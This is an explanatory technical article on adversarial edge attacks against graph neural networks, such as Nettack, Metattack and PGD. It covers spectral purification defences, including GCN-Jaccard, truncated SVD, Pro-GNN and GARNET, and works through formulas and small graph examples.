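# Defending graph neural networks by rebuilding a similarity graph and pruning suspicious edges

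## Graph neural networks, edge attacks and the spectral tools used here

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) connected by links (edges). The model computes a representation of each node by combining the node's own features with those of its neighbours. In a citation network, for instance, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the features record which words each paper contains. A GNN might be used to predict each paper's field.

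Using information from a node's neighbours makes graph neural networks accurate, but it also makes them vulnerable to attack. By adding or deleting a few edges, an attacker can change the model's prediction for a node without altering the node's own features. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) mentions fraudsters who fake connections to customers with good credit to evade fraud detection, and spammers who create fake followers to spread fake news further.

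Graph purification is a family of defences that try to remove harmful edges from a possibly attacked graph before a GNN uses it. *GARNET* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rather radical version. It sets the given edges aside, builds a new graph from a summary of the original's overall structure, prunes the new graph, and trains an ordinary GNN on the result.

### Classifying nodes with a graph convolutional network

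In node classification, a model gets one graph, the features of every node and the labels of a few nodes, and has to predict the other labels. Cora, a standard test case, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links, 1,433 word features and seven fields. When Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), probably the best-known GNN, they trained it on just 20 labelled papers per field, about 5% of the nodes. The unlabelled papers are still there during training, links and all. Only their labels are missing. (This will matter in a moment.)

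One GCN layer updates the vector $h_i$ of each node $i$ like this:

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\,\tilde d_j}}\; h_j W\Big)$$

The sum runs over the node's neighbours and the node itself. $\tilde d_i$ is the number of neighbours plus one, so dividing by the square root shrinks the contribution of nodes with many links. $W$ is a matrix of trained weights shared by all nodes, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. In the first layer, the $h_j$ are the raw features. Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers and turned the output of the second into class probabilities, so each prediction depends on everything within two steps of the node.

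A toy example shows how small a change can make such a layer predict the wrong class. Suppose each node has a single numerical feature, $W = 1$, there is no $\sigma$, and the model predicts class A when the output is positive and class B when it is negative. Node $t$ has feature 0.2. Its only neighbour, $u$, has feature 0.4 and no other links. Both have $\tilde d = 2$, so the output for $t$ is $0.2/2 + 0.4/2 = 0.3$, and the model predicts class A.

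Now the attacker links $t$ to a node $w$, which has feature −1 and already has one neighbour of its own. After the change $t$ and $w$ both have $\tilde d = 3$, and the output for $t$ becomes

$$\frac{0.2}{3} + \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{6}} - \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.067 + 0.163 - 0.333 = -0.103$$

That means class B. The features of $t$ are what they were, and so are the model's weights. One new edge did it.

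If $t$ had a second neighbour just like $u$, adding the same edge would not change the prediction, because the output would be about 0.044, still class A. The attacker would then also need to connect $t$ to a second node like $w$, which would bring the output down to about −0.22. Well-connected nodes therefore take more added edges to attack, and people who design attacks set their budgets accordingly.

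### What the attacker may do

A poisoning attack changes the graph before training. An evasion attack changes it after training, when the model's weights no longer move. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write the poisoner's problem as follows, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix (the table of ones and zeros that records which nodes have a link), $A'$ is the attacked version, $X$ holds the features, $y$ the labels and $\theta$ the model's weights:

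$$\max_{A'}\; \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X), y\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A', X), y\big)$$

The attacker looks for the graph on which the model does worst after training on that same graph. In an evasion attack, the attacker still looks for the worst graph, but $\theta^*$ comes from training on the clean graph.

The nesting makes poisoning harder to compute, since every candidate change would strictly require retraining the model. But according to Deng and colleagues, poisoning also tends to be the harder setting to defend, because the bad edges corrupt the training too. It is arguably the more natural setting as well, because the nodes to classify in a citation network are already in the graph during training, so anyone who tampers with their links also tampers with the training data. Purification before training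 is mostly a defense against poisoning.

Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack is meant to make the model misclassify one or a few chosen nodes, while a global attack is meant to lower accuracy across all the test nodes. Among targeted attacks, a direct attack changes the target's own edges, while an influencer attack can modify only other nodes and must affect the target through them.

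A budget limits how many changes the attacker can make. For targeted attacks, it is usually a handful of edges per target. For global attacks, researchers usually state it as a perturbation ratio, which is the number of edges the attacker changes divided by the number of edges in the graph. Deng and colleagues use a trimmed version of Cora with 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, so a 20% ratio allows about 1,000 changes. Researchers report both clean accuracy, which is test accuracy on the unattacked graph, and adversarial accuracy, which is test accuracy on the attacked graph.

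Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. A grey-box attacker knows the data and the training labels but not the model, and therefore develops the attack on a substitute model, called a *surrogate*, hoping that it will also damage the real one. An attacker who also knows about the defence can design the attack around it, which is called an adaptive attack. The standard attacks, as people usually run them, are not adaptive.

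### Four standard attacks

Even a small budget allows an enormous number of possible attacks. Cora-ML, a relative of Cora with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes. An attack with a budget of 5% of the edges can flip about 400 of these pairs, adding an edge where there is none and deleting it where there is one. Trying every combination is infeasible, so every practical attack uses some kind of shortcut.

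*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) presents Nettack, a targeted, grey-box attack. Nettack trains a two-layer GCN without the nonlinearity as its surrogate. It then computes exactly how far each permitted flip of an edge or a feature would push the target towards a wrong class, makes the best flip, and repeats until the budget runs out. To make the tampering hard to notice, it permits only edge flips that leave the distribution of node degrees (numbers of neighbours) statistically almost unchanged.

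Zügner and colleagues gave the attacker a budget of the target's degree plus two changes. On their Cora graph, a GCN trained on the attacked data classified 1% of the targets correctly, compared to 90% without the attack. When the attacker controlled only five of the target's neighbours and not the target itself, the GCN classified 67% correctly, so the indirect attack works, but much less well. High degree gave only a little protection, as the toy case suggests it should. Among targets with a hundred or more neighbours, 5% were still classified correctly after the direct attack.

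Metattack does the same kind of damage to a whole graph at once. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, treat the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter. Their algorithm differentiates through the training of a surrogate model to estimate how each edge flip would change the loss after training, makes the flip with the highest score, and repeats. With 5% of the edges changed, a GCN's error rate rose from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML and from 28.5% to 34.6% on Citeseer, another citation network. On the attacked Citeseer graph, the GCN did worse than a plain classifier that ignores the edges.

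I̶n one further test they separated the graph from the weights.

One experiment compared weights trained on the clean Cora-ML graph with weights trained on a poisoned copy in which 25% of the edges had been changed. The clean weights reached 85% accuracy on the clean graph and 83% on the poisoned one. The poisoned weights reached only 52%, even on the clean graph. Most of the damage is therefore in the learned weights, and cleaning the graph after training would not undo it.

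Projected gradient descent (PGD) optimizes all potential edge flips together instead of searching for them one at a time. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives each potential flip a value between 0 and 1, which can be treated as the probability of making it. Each round takes a gradient step on these values. If their total then exceeds the budget, the algorithm subtracts the same constant from each and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1, with the constant chosen so that they add up to the budget. Finally, it samples yes-or-no flips from these probabilities several times and keeps the most harmful sample that stays within the budget.

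PGD stores a value for every pair of nodes, which is impractical on large graphs. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) calculates that for ogbn-products, a shopping graph with 2.4 million nodes, the full adjacency matrix alone would take about 24 terabytes. The paper's alternative, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works on a random block of pairs at a time, keeps the promising pairs and replaces the rest with new random ones. A greedy variant, GR-BCD, makes the most promising flips outright as it goes. It needs even less memory because its block can be smaller than the budget, as *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023) explains.

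On ogbn-products, PR-BCD changed only about 2% of the edges to lower accuracy below 60%, which is roughly the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges. Those were evasion attacks, and *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) extends the method to poisoning.

Geisler and colleagues also found that earlier global attacks were weaker than they could have been, because the usual loss function, cross-entropy, uses much of the attack budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies. Losses that concentrate on nodes near the decision boundary did about twice the damage in some of their tests. A defence that performs well against an older global attack may therefore do so partly because the attack is weak.

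Researchers still use these attacks. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) includes Nettack, and *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts PGD and PR-BCD to multigraphs.

### Which edges the attackers add

Attackers mostly add edges. In Zügner and Günnemann's analysis of Metattack on Cora-ML, about 80% of the changes were insertions, and 71.4% of all changes were insertions between nodes of different classes. Most deletions removed edges between nodes of the same class. An adversarial edge is one that an attacker has added to make the GNN misclassify nodes, and a purifier mainly has to find these edges.

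Whether an edge between classes looks out of place depends on the graph. In a homophilic graph, linked nodes mostly share a label; in a heterophilic graph, they mostly do not. The homophily score is the share of edges that join two nodes with the same label. Deng and colleagues report these values for their test graphs:

| Graph | Nodes represent | Nodes | Edges | Homophily score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
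| Cora | research papers | 2,485 | 5,069 | 0.80 |
| Pubmed | medical papers | 19,717 | 44,324 | 0.80 |
| ogbn-arxiv | research papers | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 0.66 |
| ogbn-products | products on sale | 2,449,029 | 61,859,140 | 0.81 |
| Chameleon | Wikipedia articles | 2,277 | 62,792 | 0.23 |
| Squirrel | Wikipedia articles | 5,201 | 396,846 | 0.22 |

On Squirrel, nearly four in five of the perfectly legitimate edges cross between classes, so "these two nodes seem different" is poor evidence of an attack there. (A plain GCN, which averages over neighbours, also does badly on such graphs even when nobody attacks it.)

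On homophilic graphs too, an attack's damage evidently depends heavily on which pairs of nodes it joins, not only on whether they belong to different classes. Zügner and Günnemann compared Metattack with a baseline that uses all the true labels to delete random edges within classes and add random edges between them. At the same 5% budget on Cora-ML, the baseline raised the GCN's error rate from 16.6% to only 18.0%, while Metattack raised it to 24.5%.

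Zügner and Günnemann looked at the length of the shortest path between the two nodes before the attack, the nodes' degrees, and the number of shortest paths that run through the new edge. None of these cleanly separated adversarial edges from ordinary ones, though adversarial edges were slightly more likely to join nodes that had been far apart and had few links. This is weak evidence, but it suggests using measures of distance that take in more of the graph than one shortest path. Spectral graph theory provides such measures.

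### The Laplacian, and eigenvectors as coordinates

The graph Laplacian is $L = D - A$, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $D$ is the degree matrix, which has each node's number of neighbours on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its usefulness comes from one identity, which von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, derives in a few lines. Give every node $i$ a number $f_i$. Then

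$$f^\top L f = \sum_{\text{edges } (i,j)} (f_i - f_j)^2$$

The result is small when linked nodes have similar numbers, and large when the numbers jump across edges.

An eigenvector of $L$ assigns each node a number such that multiplying by $L$ only rescales the numbers, by a factor called the eigenvalue. For an eigenvector of length one, the sum above equals the eigenvalue, so eigenvectors with small eigenvalues vary slowly across the graph. By convention, these come first. The first eigenvector always has eigenvalue 0 and, in a connected graph, gives every node the same number, so only the later ones help tell nodes apart, and the next few are of most interest.

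For three nodes in a row, a–b–c, the unnormalized graph Laplacian has eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3, with eigenvectors (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1) before scaling to length one. The entries of the second eigenvector follow the order of the nodes in the row, with a at one end, b in the middle and c at the other end. The entries of the third alternate in sign from each node to the next.

On larger graphs, the same method uses node $i$'s entries in the first $r$ eigenvectors as its $r$ coordinates. Nodes in the same densely linked region tend to land close together, even if they share no edge. This is a good heuristic, but it can fail. Von Luxburg describes a family of ladder-shaped graphs that can be split in half by cutting two edges, but splitting them by the second eigenvector cuts more and more edges as the ladder grows.

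The normalised Laplacian rescales by degree:

$$L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1/2} L\, D^{-1/2} = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The corresponding sum over edges compares $f_i/\sqrt{d_i}$ with $f_j/\sqrt{d_j}$, where $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$. All the eigenvalues now lie between 0 and 2.

Apart from the extra link from each node to itself, $D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$ is the matrix by which a GCN layer multiplies the features. It scales any eigenvector of $L_{\text{norm}}$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - \lambda$. Slowly varying patterns ($\lambda$ near 0) therefore pass through almost unchanged, and patterns with $\lambda$ near 1 nearly vanish. The first eigenvectors thus describe a part of the graph that a GCN uses.

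### Effective resistance

Imagine every edge as a one-ohm resistor. The effective resistance between two nodes is the voltage between them when one unit of current enters at the first and leaves at the second. *Graph Sparsification by Effective Resistances* (2008) gives both this definition and the formula in terms of the Laplacian, which one can write out over the eigenvectors $u_k$ (scaled to length one) and eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of a connected graph:

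$$R_{ij} = \sum_{k \ge 2} \frac{\big(u_k(i) - u_k(j)\big)^2}{\lambda_k}$$

If we divide each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, the effective resistance between two nodes is the squared distance between their coordinates. This scaling gives the most weight to the slowly varying eigenvectors.

In the row a–b–c, the resistance between a and c is 2 because the current has to cross two resistors. Adding an edge between a and c gives the current a second, direct route of one ohm, and the resistance falls to 2/3. The shortest-path distance also falls, from 2 to 1, but it depends only on the shortest route, whereas effective resistance depends on every route and falls as more or shorter ones are added. An edge that is the *only* route between its two ends has resistance 1, the highest value an edge can have in an unweighted graph. An edge inside a dense cluster has much less because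 there are many other routes between its ends.

Random walks lead to the same quantity. Von Luxburg defines the commute distance between two nodes as the average number of steps that a walker, who picks a random edge at each node, needs to get from one to the other and back. It equals the effective resistance times the sum of all the degrees. (For a and c in the original row: 2 × 4 = 8 steps.)

### Nearest-neighbour graphs, an example graph and the procedure

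Once the nodes have coordinates, one can build a new graph from them. A *k*-nearest-neighbour (kNN) graph links each node to the *k* nodes closest to it, but this relation isn't symmetric. If three points lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and *k* = 1, the nearest neighbour of the point at 3 is the point at 1, but the nearest neighbour of the point at 1 is the point at 0. Von Luxburg gives two ways to make the graph symmetric. The usual kNN graph keeps an edge if *either* node is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours, which gives two edges in this example. The mutual kNN graph keeps an edge only if both are, which leaves the point at 3 with no edges.

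A small graph is useful for trying out the steps of a purifier. It has eight nodes in two classes, 1 to 4 and 5 to 8. Every pair of nodes within a class shares an edge, which makes six edges per class. The attacker has added one adversarial edge, 4–5, the only connection between the classes. Nodes 4 and 5 therefore have degree 4, and the other six have degree 3. Adding one edge to the original 12 is a perturbation ratio of about 8%.

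GARNET rests on a bet that a limited number of bad edges disturbs the broad shape of a graph much less than it disturbs individual neighbourhoods. The procedure has four steps:

1. Embed the nodes, using coordinates from the first eigenvectors of the attacked graph's normalised Laplacian (in GARNET's case a weighted spectral embedding, which scales each eigenvector according to its eigenvalue).
2. Link each node to its nearest neighbours in the embedding. The resulting kNN graph is the base graph, and it replaces the edges of the attacked graph.
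3. Prune the base graph, removing the edges that a spectral test marks as suspicious.
4. Train an ordinary GNN, the backbone, on the edges that are left.

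## Earlier filters: feature similarity and low-rank approximation

GARNET grew out of two earlier observations about attacks. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019), Wu, Wang and colleagues found that attackers tend to add edges between nodes with dissimilar features. In *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (2020), Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues found that Nettack mostly changes the small singular values of the adjacency matrix, which roughly capture its fine detail, and barely changes the large ones. Each group built a filter from its observation, and a third method, Pro-GNN, combines the two ideas.

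### GCN-Jaccard: deleting edges between dissimilar nodes

Wu and colleagues arrived at their filter through an experiment on a single node that a GCN classified correctly. After they attacked the node with Nettack, the GCN gave it a wrong label with a confidence of 0.998. They then retrained the GCN on the same attacked graph with the edge weights as trainable parameters, and it classified the node correctly with a confidence of 0.912. Most of the edges between the target and nodes that shared no features with it had received low weights. In the clean graph, the target shared at least one feature with every neighbour, so the attack had added all the edges to nodes without shared features.

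If that is what the training learns, one can skip the training and delete such edges directly. To measure the overlap between nodes $u$ and $v$, Wu and colleagues use the Jaccard similarity:

$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}$$

$M_{11}$ is the number of features that both nodes have, and $M_{10}$ and $M_{01}$ count the features that only one of them has. Suppose two Cora papers contain 15 dictionary words each and share three of them. Then $M_{11} = 3$ and $M_{10} = M_{01} = 12$, so the score is 3/27, or about 0.11. The other 1,406 words in the dictionary appear in neither paper, and the formula ignores them. (A measure that counted shared absences as agreement would rate almost any two papers about 98% alike.)

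For word lists like these, even a score of 0.11 indicates real similarity. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, Nettack attacked a node with three neighbours by deleting an edge with a score of 0.113 and adding two edges with a score of 0. The filter would remove both added edges, but it would not restore the deleted one because it can only delete edges.

GCN-Jaccard makes a single pass over the edges before training, deletes those with low scores (in the experiments, only those with a score of exactly 0), and trains an ordinary GCN on the rest. The filtering added less than eight seconds to the training time. Accuracy on the clean graphs barely changed, from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. Among 40 nodes attacked with Nettack, the GCN without the filter classified 2.5% correctly on either graph. With the filter, it classified 60% correctly on Cora-ML and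 77.5% on Citeseer. The filter did as well or better against three other targeted attacks, so all four evidently tend to add the same kind of edge.

How well the Jaccard filter works depends on the graph. It assumes homophily, or at least that linked nodes resemble each other, and Deng and colleagues note that methods with this assumption do rather poorly on heterophilic graphs. It also needs node features that carry information about which nodes are linked. Polblogs, a network of political blogs that often appears in these tests, has no node features. The Jaccard formula doesn't apply to continuous features, so *Are All Edges Necessary?* (Gu, Li and Chen, 2022) uses cosine similarity for them instead. On ogbn-arxiv and ogbn-products, Deng and colleagues measured a loss of about three points of clean accuracy with GCN-Jaccard. An attacker who knows the filter's rule can also use only edges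 that pass it, which is how Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted Nettack.

### Truncated SVD: keeping only the broad pattern

Entezari and colleagues' filter ignores similarity between individual pairs and works on the adjacency matrix as a whole. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple layers:

$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

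In each layer $u_i v_i^\top$, every row is a multiple of $v_i^\top$, so the layer has rank 1. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the layer's weight. For the adjacency matrix of an undirected graph, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. Keeping only the first $r$ layers gives the low-rank approximation $A_r$, and no other matrix of rank $r$ is closer to $A$ in total squared difference.

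Researchers call the layers with small singular values "high-rank" because they come late in the order, so a "high-rank attack" mostly changes small singular values.

This is to be expected of Nettack because a direct attack on a node of degree $d$ changes only edges of that node, with a usual budget of $d + 2$ changes. Taken alone, the changes form a star. The largest singular value of a star with $n$ edges is $\sqrt{n}$, so the attack's is at most $\sqrt{d+2}$. If the $r$-th singular value of the graph is larger than that, truncating at rank $r$ should discard most of the attack. Entezari and colleagues estimated that the degree is too high for this to work at rank 10 for 0.13% of nodes in Citeseer, 0.19% in Cora-ML and 0.37% in Polblogs. The argument is a heuristic, because the layers of the attacked matrix are not simply the clean layers together with the attack's layers.

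The input to the defence is the attacked adjacency matrix, and in the original version the feature matrix too. The output is the rank-$r$ approximation of each, on which one trains a GCN. Entezari and colleagues tried ranks of 5, 10, 15 and 50 and got the best results with 10. These are the shares of target nodes that the GCN classified correctly:

| | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
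| GCN, clean graph | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| GCN, after Nettack | 2% | 1% | 9% |
| GCN on rank-10 matrices, clean graph | 80% | 76% | 84% |
| GCN on rank-10 matrices, after Nettack | 64% | 59% | 62% |

The eight-node example graph is small enough to follow what the truncation does. Before the attack its singular values are 3, 3 and six 1s. Adding the adversarial edge 4–5 moves the two large ones only to 3.30 and 2.79, while one of the small ones rises from 1 to 1.79 and another drops to 0.30. The rank-2 approximation of the attacked graph then has these weights:

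| Pairs of nodes | Number of pairs | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | 12 | 1 | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| The adversarial edge 4–5 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Node 4 or 5 with the rest of the other class | 6 | 0 | 0.15 |
| All other pairs across classes | 9 | 0 | −0.03 |

The adversarial edge has lost almost two thirds of its weight, while the genuine edges have lost only about a quarter. But the graph had 13 edges, and it is now a matrix in which all 28 pairs of nodes have nonzero weights, nine of them negative.

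The density is a serious problem on real graphs. Pubmed has about 44,000 edges, but its full matrix has about 389 million entries. Deng and colleagues ran out of GPU memory on Pubmed when they combined truncated SVD with GPRGNN, a GNN whose learned filter can adapt to heterophilic graphs. The negative weights are also harmful, because a GCN layer subtracts a neighbour's features where the weight is negative. Deng and colleagues blame these weights for the defence's poor results with GPRGNN on heterophilic graphs.

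Truncation also discards information. Cora's adjacency matrix has a rank of about 2,200, so a rank-50 approximation keeps only 50 of its roughly 2,200 layers. In Deng and colleagues' tests on unattacked Cora, this approximation lowered a GCN's accuracy from 80.96% to 72.65% on the nodes they used as Nettack's targets, and from 81.35% to 73.86% on the whole test set. Accuracy rose again as they increased the rank.

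An eight-point loss in accuracy is probably near the upper end for this method on Cora. When Deng and colleagues used GPRGNN instead of the GCN, accuracy on the target nodes fell only from 83.04% to 81.68%. When Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020) tuned the rank on validation data in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, a GCN lost about three points. Still, all of these Cora experiments show some loss, and it affects people whose graph nobody has attacked.

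### Pro-GNN: learning the graph and the network together

Jin, Ma and colleagues introduced Pro-GNN, which replaces the one-off truncation with an optimisation problem. The purified graph is a matrix $S$ of trainable edge weights, and the algorithm adjusts $S$ and the GNN's weights $\theta$ to minimise a single loss:

$$\|A - S\|_F^2 + \alpha \|S\|_1 + \beta \|S\|_* + \lambda\, \mathrm{tr}(X^\top \hat{L} X) + \gamma\, \ell_{\text{GNN}}(\theta, S, X, y)$$

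- $\|A - S\|_F^2$, the sum of squared differences, keeps $S$ close to the given graph, since an inconspicuous attack cannot have changed very much.
- $\|S\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries, which favours a sparse graph.
- $\|S\|_*$, the nuclear norm, adds up the singular values and so favours low rank.
- $\mathrm{tr}(X^\top \hat{L} X)$ is the sum over edges from the previous section, with $\hat L$ as the normalised Laplacian of $S$ and each node feature in turn as the numbers on the nodes. It is large when $S$ puts weight on edges between dissimilar nodes. This is the idea behind GCN-Jaccard in a softer form.
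- $\ell_{\text{GNN}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the labelled nodes.

The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much each term matters.

The algorithm alternates between training the GNN with $S$ fixed and updating $S$. Each update takes a gradient step on the smooth terms, computes an SVD, subtracts the same constant from every singular value (setting any that would become negative to zero), and shrinks the individual entries in the same way. Finally, it makes $S$ symmetric and clips every weight to the range from 0 to 1. This reduces accuracy on a clean graph less than truncated SVD does. On unattacked Cora, a GCN trained this way reached 82.98% accuracy, against 83.50% for a plain GCN.

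Jin, Ma and colleagues also tested a two-stage version, which first cleans the graph without the GNN loss and then trains a GCN on the result. Its accuracy on clean Cora was only 73.31%. But after Metattack changed 25% of the edges, it got 70.57%, slightly above the joint version's 69.72%. So joint training mainly protected accuracy on clean and lightly attacked graphs. GARNET goes back to two stages, so it has to preserve the clean structure another way.

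Pro-GNN is slow because it repeats the decomposition throughout training. According to Deng and colleagues, it decomposes a dense matrix at every epoch (one round of training). They estimated that ten runs on Pubmed would take 30 days, and switched to a truncated SVD on the advice of Pro-GNN's developers. They also found the results very sensitive to the constants in the loss. If the weights on sparsity and feature similarity are too large, a graph with no edges minimizes the loss. The feature similarity term also brings back the assumption of homophily.

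### How general is the high-rank observation?

The original evidence came from Nettack, and the square-root argument applies only to changes around a single node. A global attack that can change up to a thousand edges has no single target whose degree would limit the attack's weight.

Jin, Ma and colleagues found that Metattack quickly raises the rank of Cora's adjacency matrix, and that removing the adversarial edges lowers the rank faster than removing ordinary ones. Yet truncated SVD did badly against Metattack in their tests. With 25% of Cora's edges changed, a plain GCN reached 47.53% accuracy and a GCN with truncated SVD 52.06%, while a network that ignored the edges reached 62.12%. On Pubmed, SVD's accuracy hardly fell under the same attack, but the network without edges was still more accurate, by 84.14% to 82.72%.

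A simple case suggests why the number of changes matters so much. Take a graph of two equal communities with $m$ edges inside them and none between them. The pattern that gives +1 to every node in one community and −1 to every node in the other has eigenvalue 1 in the normalised adjacency matrix $D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$, the highest value possible. If an attacker adds $k$ edges between the communities and spreads them evenly, that eigenvalue falls to about $(m-k)/(m+k)$. For a graph with as many edges as Cora, five added edges bring it to 0.998, and a 20% perturbation ratio brings it to 0.67. A large attack can thus change a dominant part of the spectrum quite a lot. (The pattern itself stays the same in this example, and node coordinates taken from it would still separate the communities. This is somewhat encouraging for GARNET.)

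Chang, Rong and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks*, examined the question more formally and called the justification for the SVD defence inaccurate. Their analysis starts from a formula for how much an eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the normalised adjacency matrix changes when an attacker adds the edge $i$–$j$, where $f$ is the eigenvector:

$$\Delta\lambda = 2 f_i f_j - \lambda\,(f_i^2 + f_j^2)$$

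For a slowly varying pattern, $\lambda$ is near 1 and the change is about $-(f_i - f_j)^2$. For a pattern that alternates from neighbour to neighbour, $\lambda$ is near −1 and the change is about $(f_i + f_j)^2$. The slow pattern is therefore more stable only if the new edge joins nodes with similar enough values in it. Edges within a community meet this condition easily, but edges between communities may not, because slow patterns differ more between communities than other patterns do. Attackers tend to add edges between communities, at least where communities and classes coincide.

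Chang and colleagues also prove that slow patterns are more robust than fast ones when their eigenvalues fall within a certain interval. The proof assumes that the eigenvectors form an orthonormal basis with no negative entries. No graph with an edge strictly satisfies this assumption, because two non-negative vectors are orthogonal only if they are never non-zero at the same node. Each vector in a full basis would therefore be non-zero at only one node, and the matrix could have no off-diagonal entries. The formula for $\Delta\lambda$ still holds as a first-order estimate if the eigenvectors are rescaled by node degree, which is enough to support the warning, but it is less clear how useful the interval is.

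The comparison also differs slightly from the one Entezari and colleagues had in mind. An eigenvalue near −1 corresponds to a pattern that changes rapidly between neighboring nodes, but truncated SVD would keep that pattern because its singular value is large.

Entezari and colleagues looked for a counterexample by building LowBlow, an attack that moves Nettack's changes into the dominant layers. Against it, their rank-10 defence classified only 31% to 38% of the targets correctly. But LowBlow altered the degrees of the best-connected nodes enough for a statistical test to detect it. When they allowed only changes that preserve the degree distribution, the attack went back to affecting mainly the small singular values. They concluded that unnoticeable attacks are high-rank in general, which is a lot to infer from variants of one attack and one definition of "unnoticeable". Some later work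 simply adopts this conclusion. *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network* (2022), for example, cites the Nettack result and then treats it as a property of attackers in general.

So the observation is a good guide to small attacks around single nodes, and a much less certain one for large global attacks.

### Keeping the graph sparse without losing it

Gu and colleagues argue that a purification method must first preserve performance on clean data, since defenders don't know whether anyone has attacked their graph and usually nobody has. They used the SVD approximation only to score edges, deleting the low-scoring ones to keep the graph sparse. It was the only score they compared that lowered clean accuracy by more than two points, so they decided it did not qualify as a purification method.

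Raising the rank would keep more of the clean graph, but computing thousands of layers takes too much computation on a large graph, and the attack is supposed to be in the late layers. Keeping only the largest few entries in each row would make the approximation sparse. But Deng and colleagues point out that doing this naively requires computing the full dense matrix first, so the memory problem remains. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (Alchihabi and En, 2023) starts from a truncated SVD, refines the low-rank graph jointly with the GNN, and prunes weak connections along the way.

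GARNET also computes only a few dominant layers. It must use them to recover most of the clean graph's edges and leave out the adversarial ones, without storing a dense matrix.

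## Embedding the nodes and building the nearest-neighbour graph

GARNET's first phase embeds the nodes and finds each node's nearest neighbours. The user chooses the number of coordinates per node, $r$, and the number of neighbours per node, $k$. In the standard version, this phase does not use the node features, and it uses the original edges only to compute the coordinates.

### The weighted spectral embedding

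Deng and colleagues start from the $r$ smallest eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_r$ of the attacked graph's normalised Laplacian and the matching eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_r$, each of length one. They multiply every eigenvector by a weight and put the results side by side as the columns of a matrix with one row per node:

$$V = \Big[\sqrt{|1-\lambda_1|}\;v_1,\; \dots,\; \sqrt{|1-\lambda_r|}\;v_r\Big]$$

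Row $i$ of this matrix, $V_i$, is the weighted spectral embedding of node $i$. The weight is 1 for an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, about 0.71 for one with eigenvalue 0.5, and 0 for one with eigenvalue 1.

Multiplying $V$ by its transpose shows the reason for the weight. Entry $(i,j)$ of $VV^\top$ is the sum of $|1-\lambda_k|\,v_k(i)\,v_k(j)$ over the $r$ eigenvectors, and $1-\lambda_k$ is the eigenvalue of $v_k$ in the normalised adjacency matrix $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$. Deng and colleagues prove that $VV^\top$ equals the rank-$r$ approximation of this matrix from truncated SVD, provided the matrix's $r$ largest eigenvalues in magnitude are all non-negative. $V$ therefore holds the same information as the dense approximation but, for Cora with $r = 50$, stores about 124,000 numbers instead of 6.2 million.

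These weights are much flatter than those of effective resistance, which also turns eigenvectors into coordinates. In a squared distance between rows of $V$, an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.01 counts about twice as much as one with eigenvalue 0.5, compared with fifty times as much under the $1/\lambda$ weights of effective resistance. The slowest-varying patterns therefore dominate GARNET's distances less, and medium-scale structure has more influence.

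### What goes missing when large eigenvalues are negative

The condition about non-negative eigenvalues is demanding. Truncated SVD picks eigenvalues by magnitude, so it keeps a pattern with eigenvalue −0.9 ahead of one with eigenvalue 0.8. GARNET picks the smallest Laplacian eigenvalues, which correspond to the largest signed eigenvalues of the normalised adjacency matrix, so it ranks the pattern with −0.9 near last. If the condition fails but $\lambda_r$ is at most 1, $VV^\top$ is still the closest rank-$r$ matrix without negative eigenvalues, but no longer the closest rank-$r$ matrix overall.

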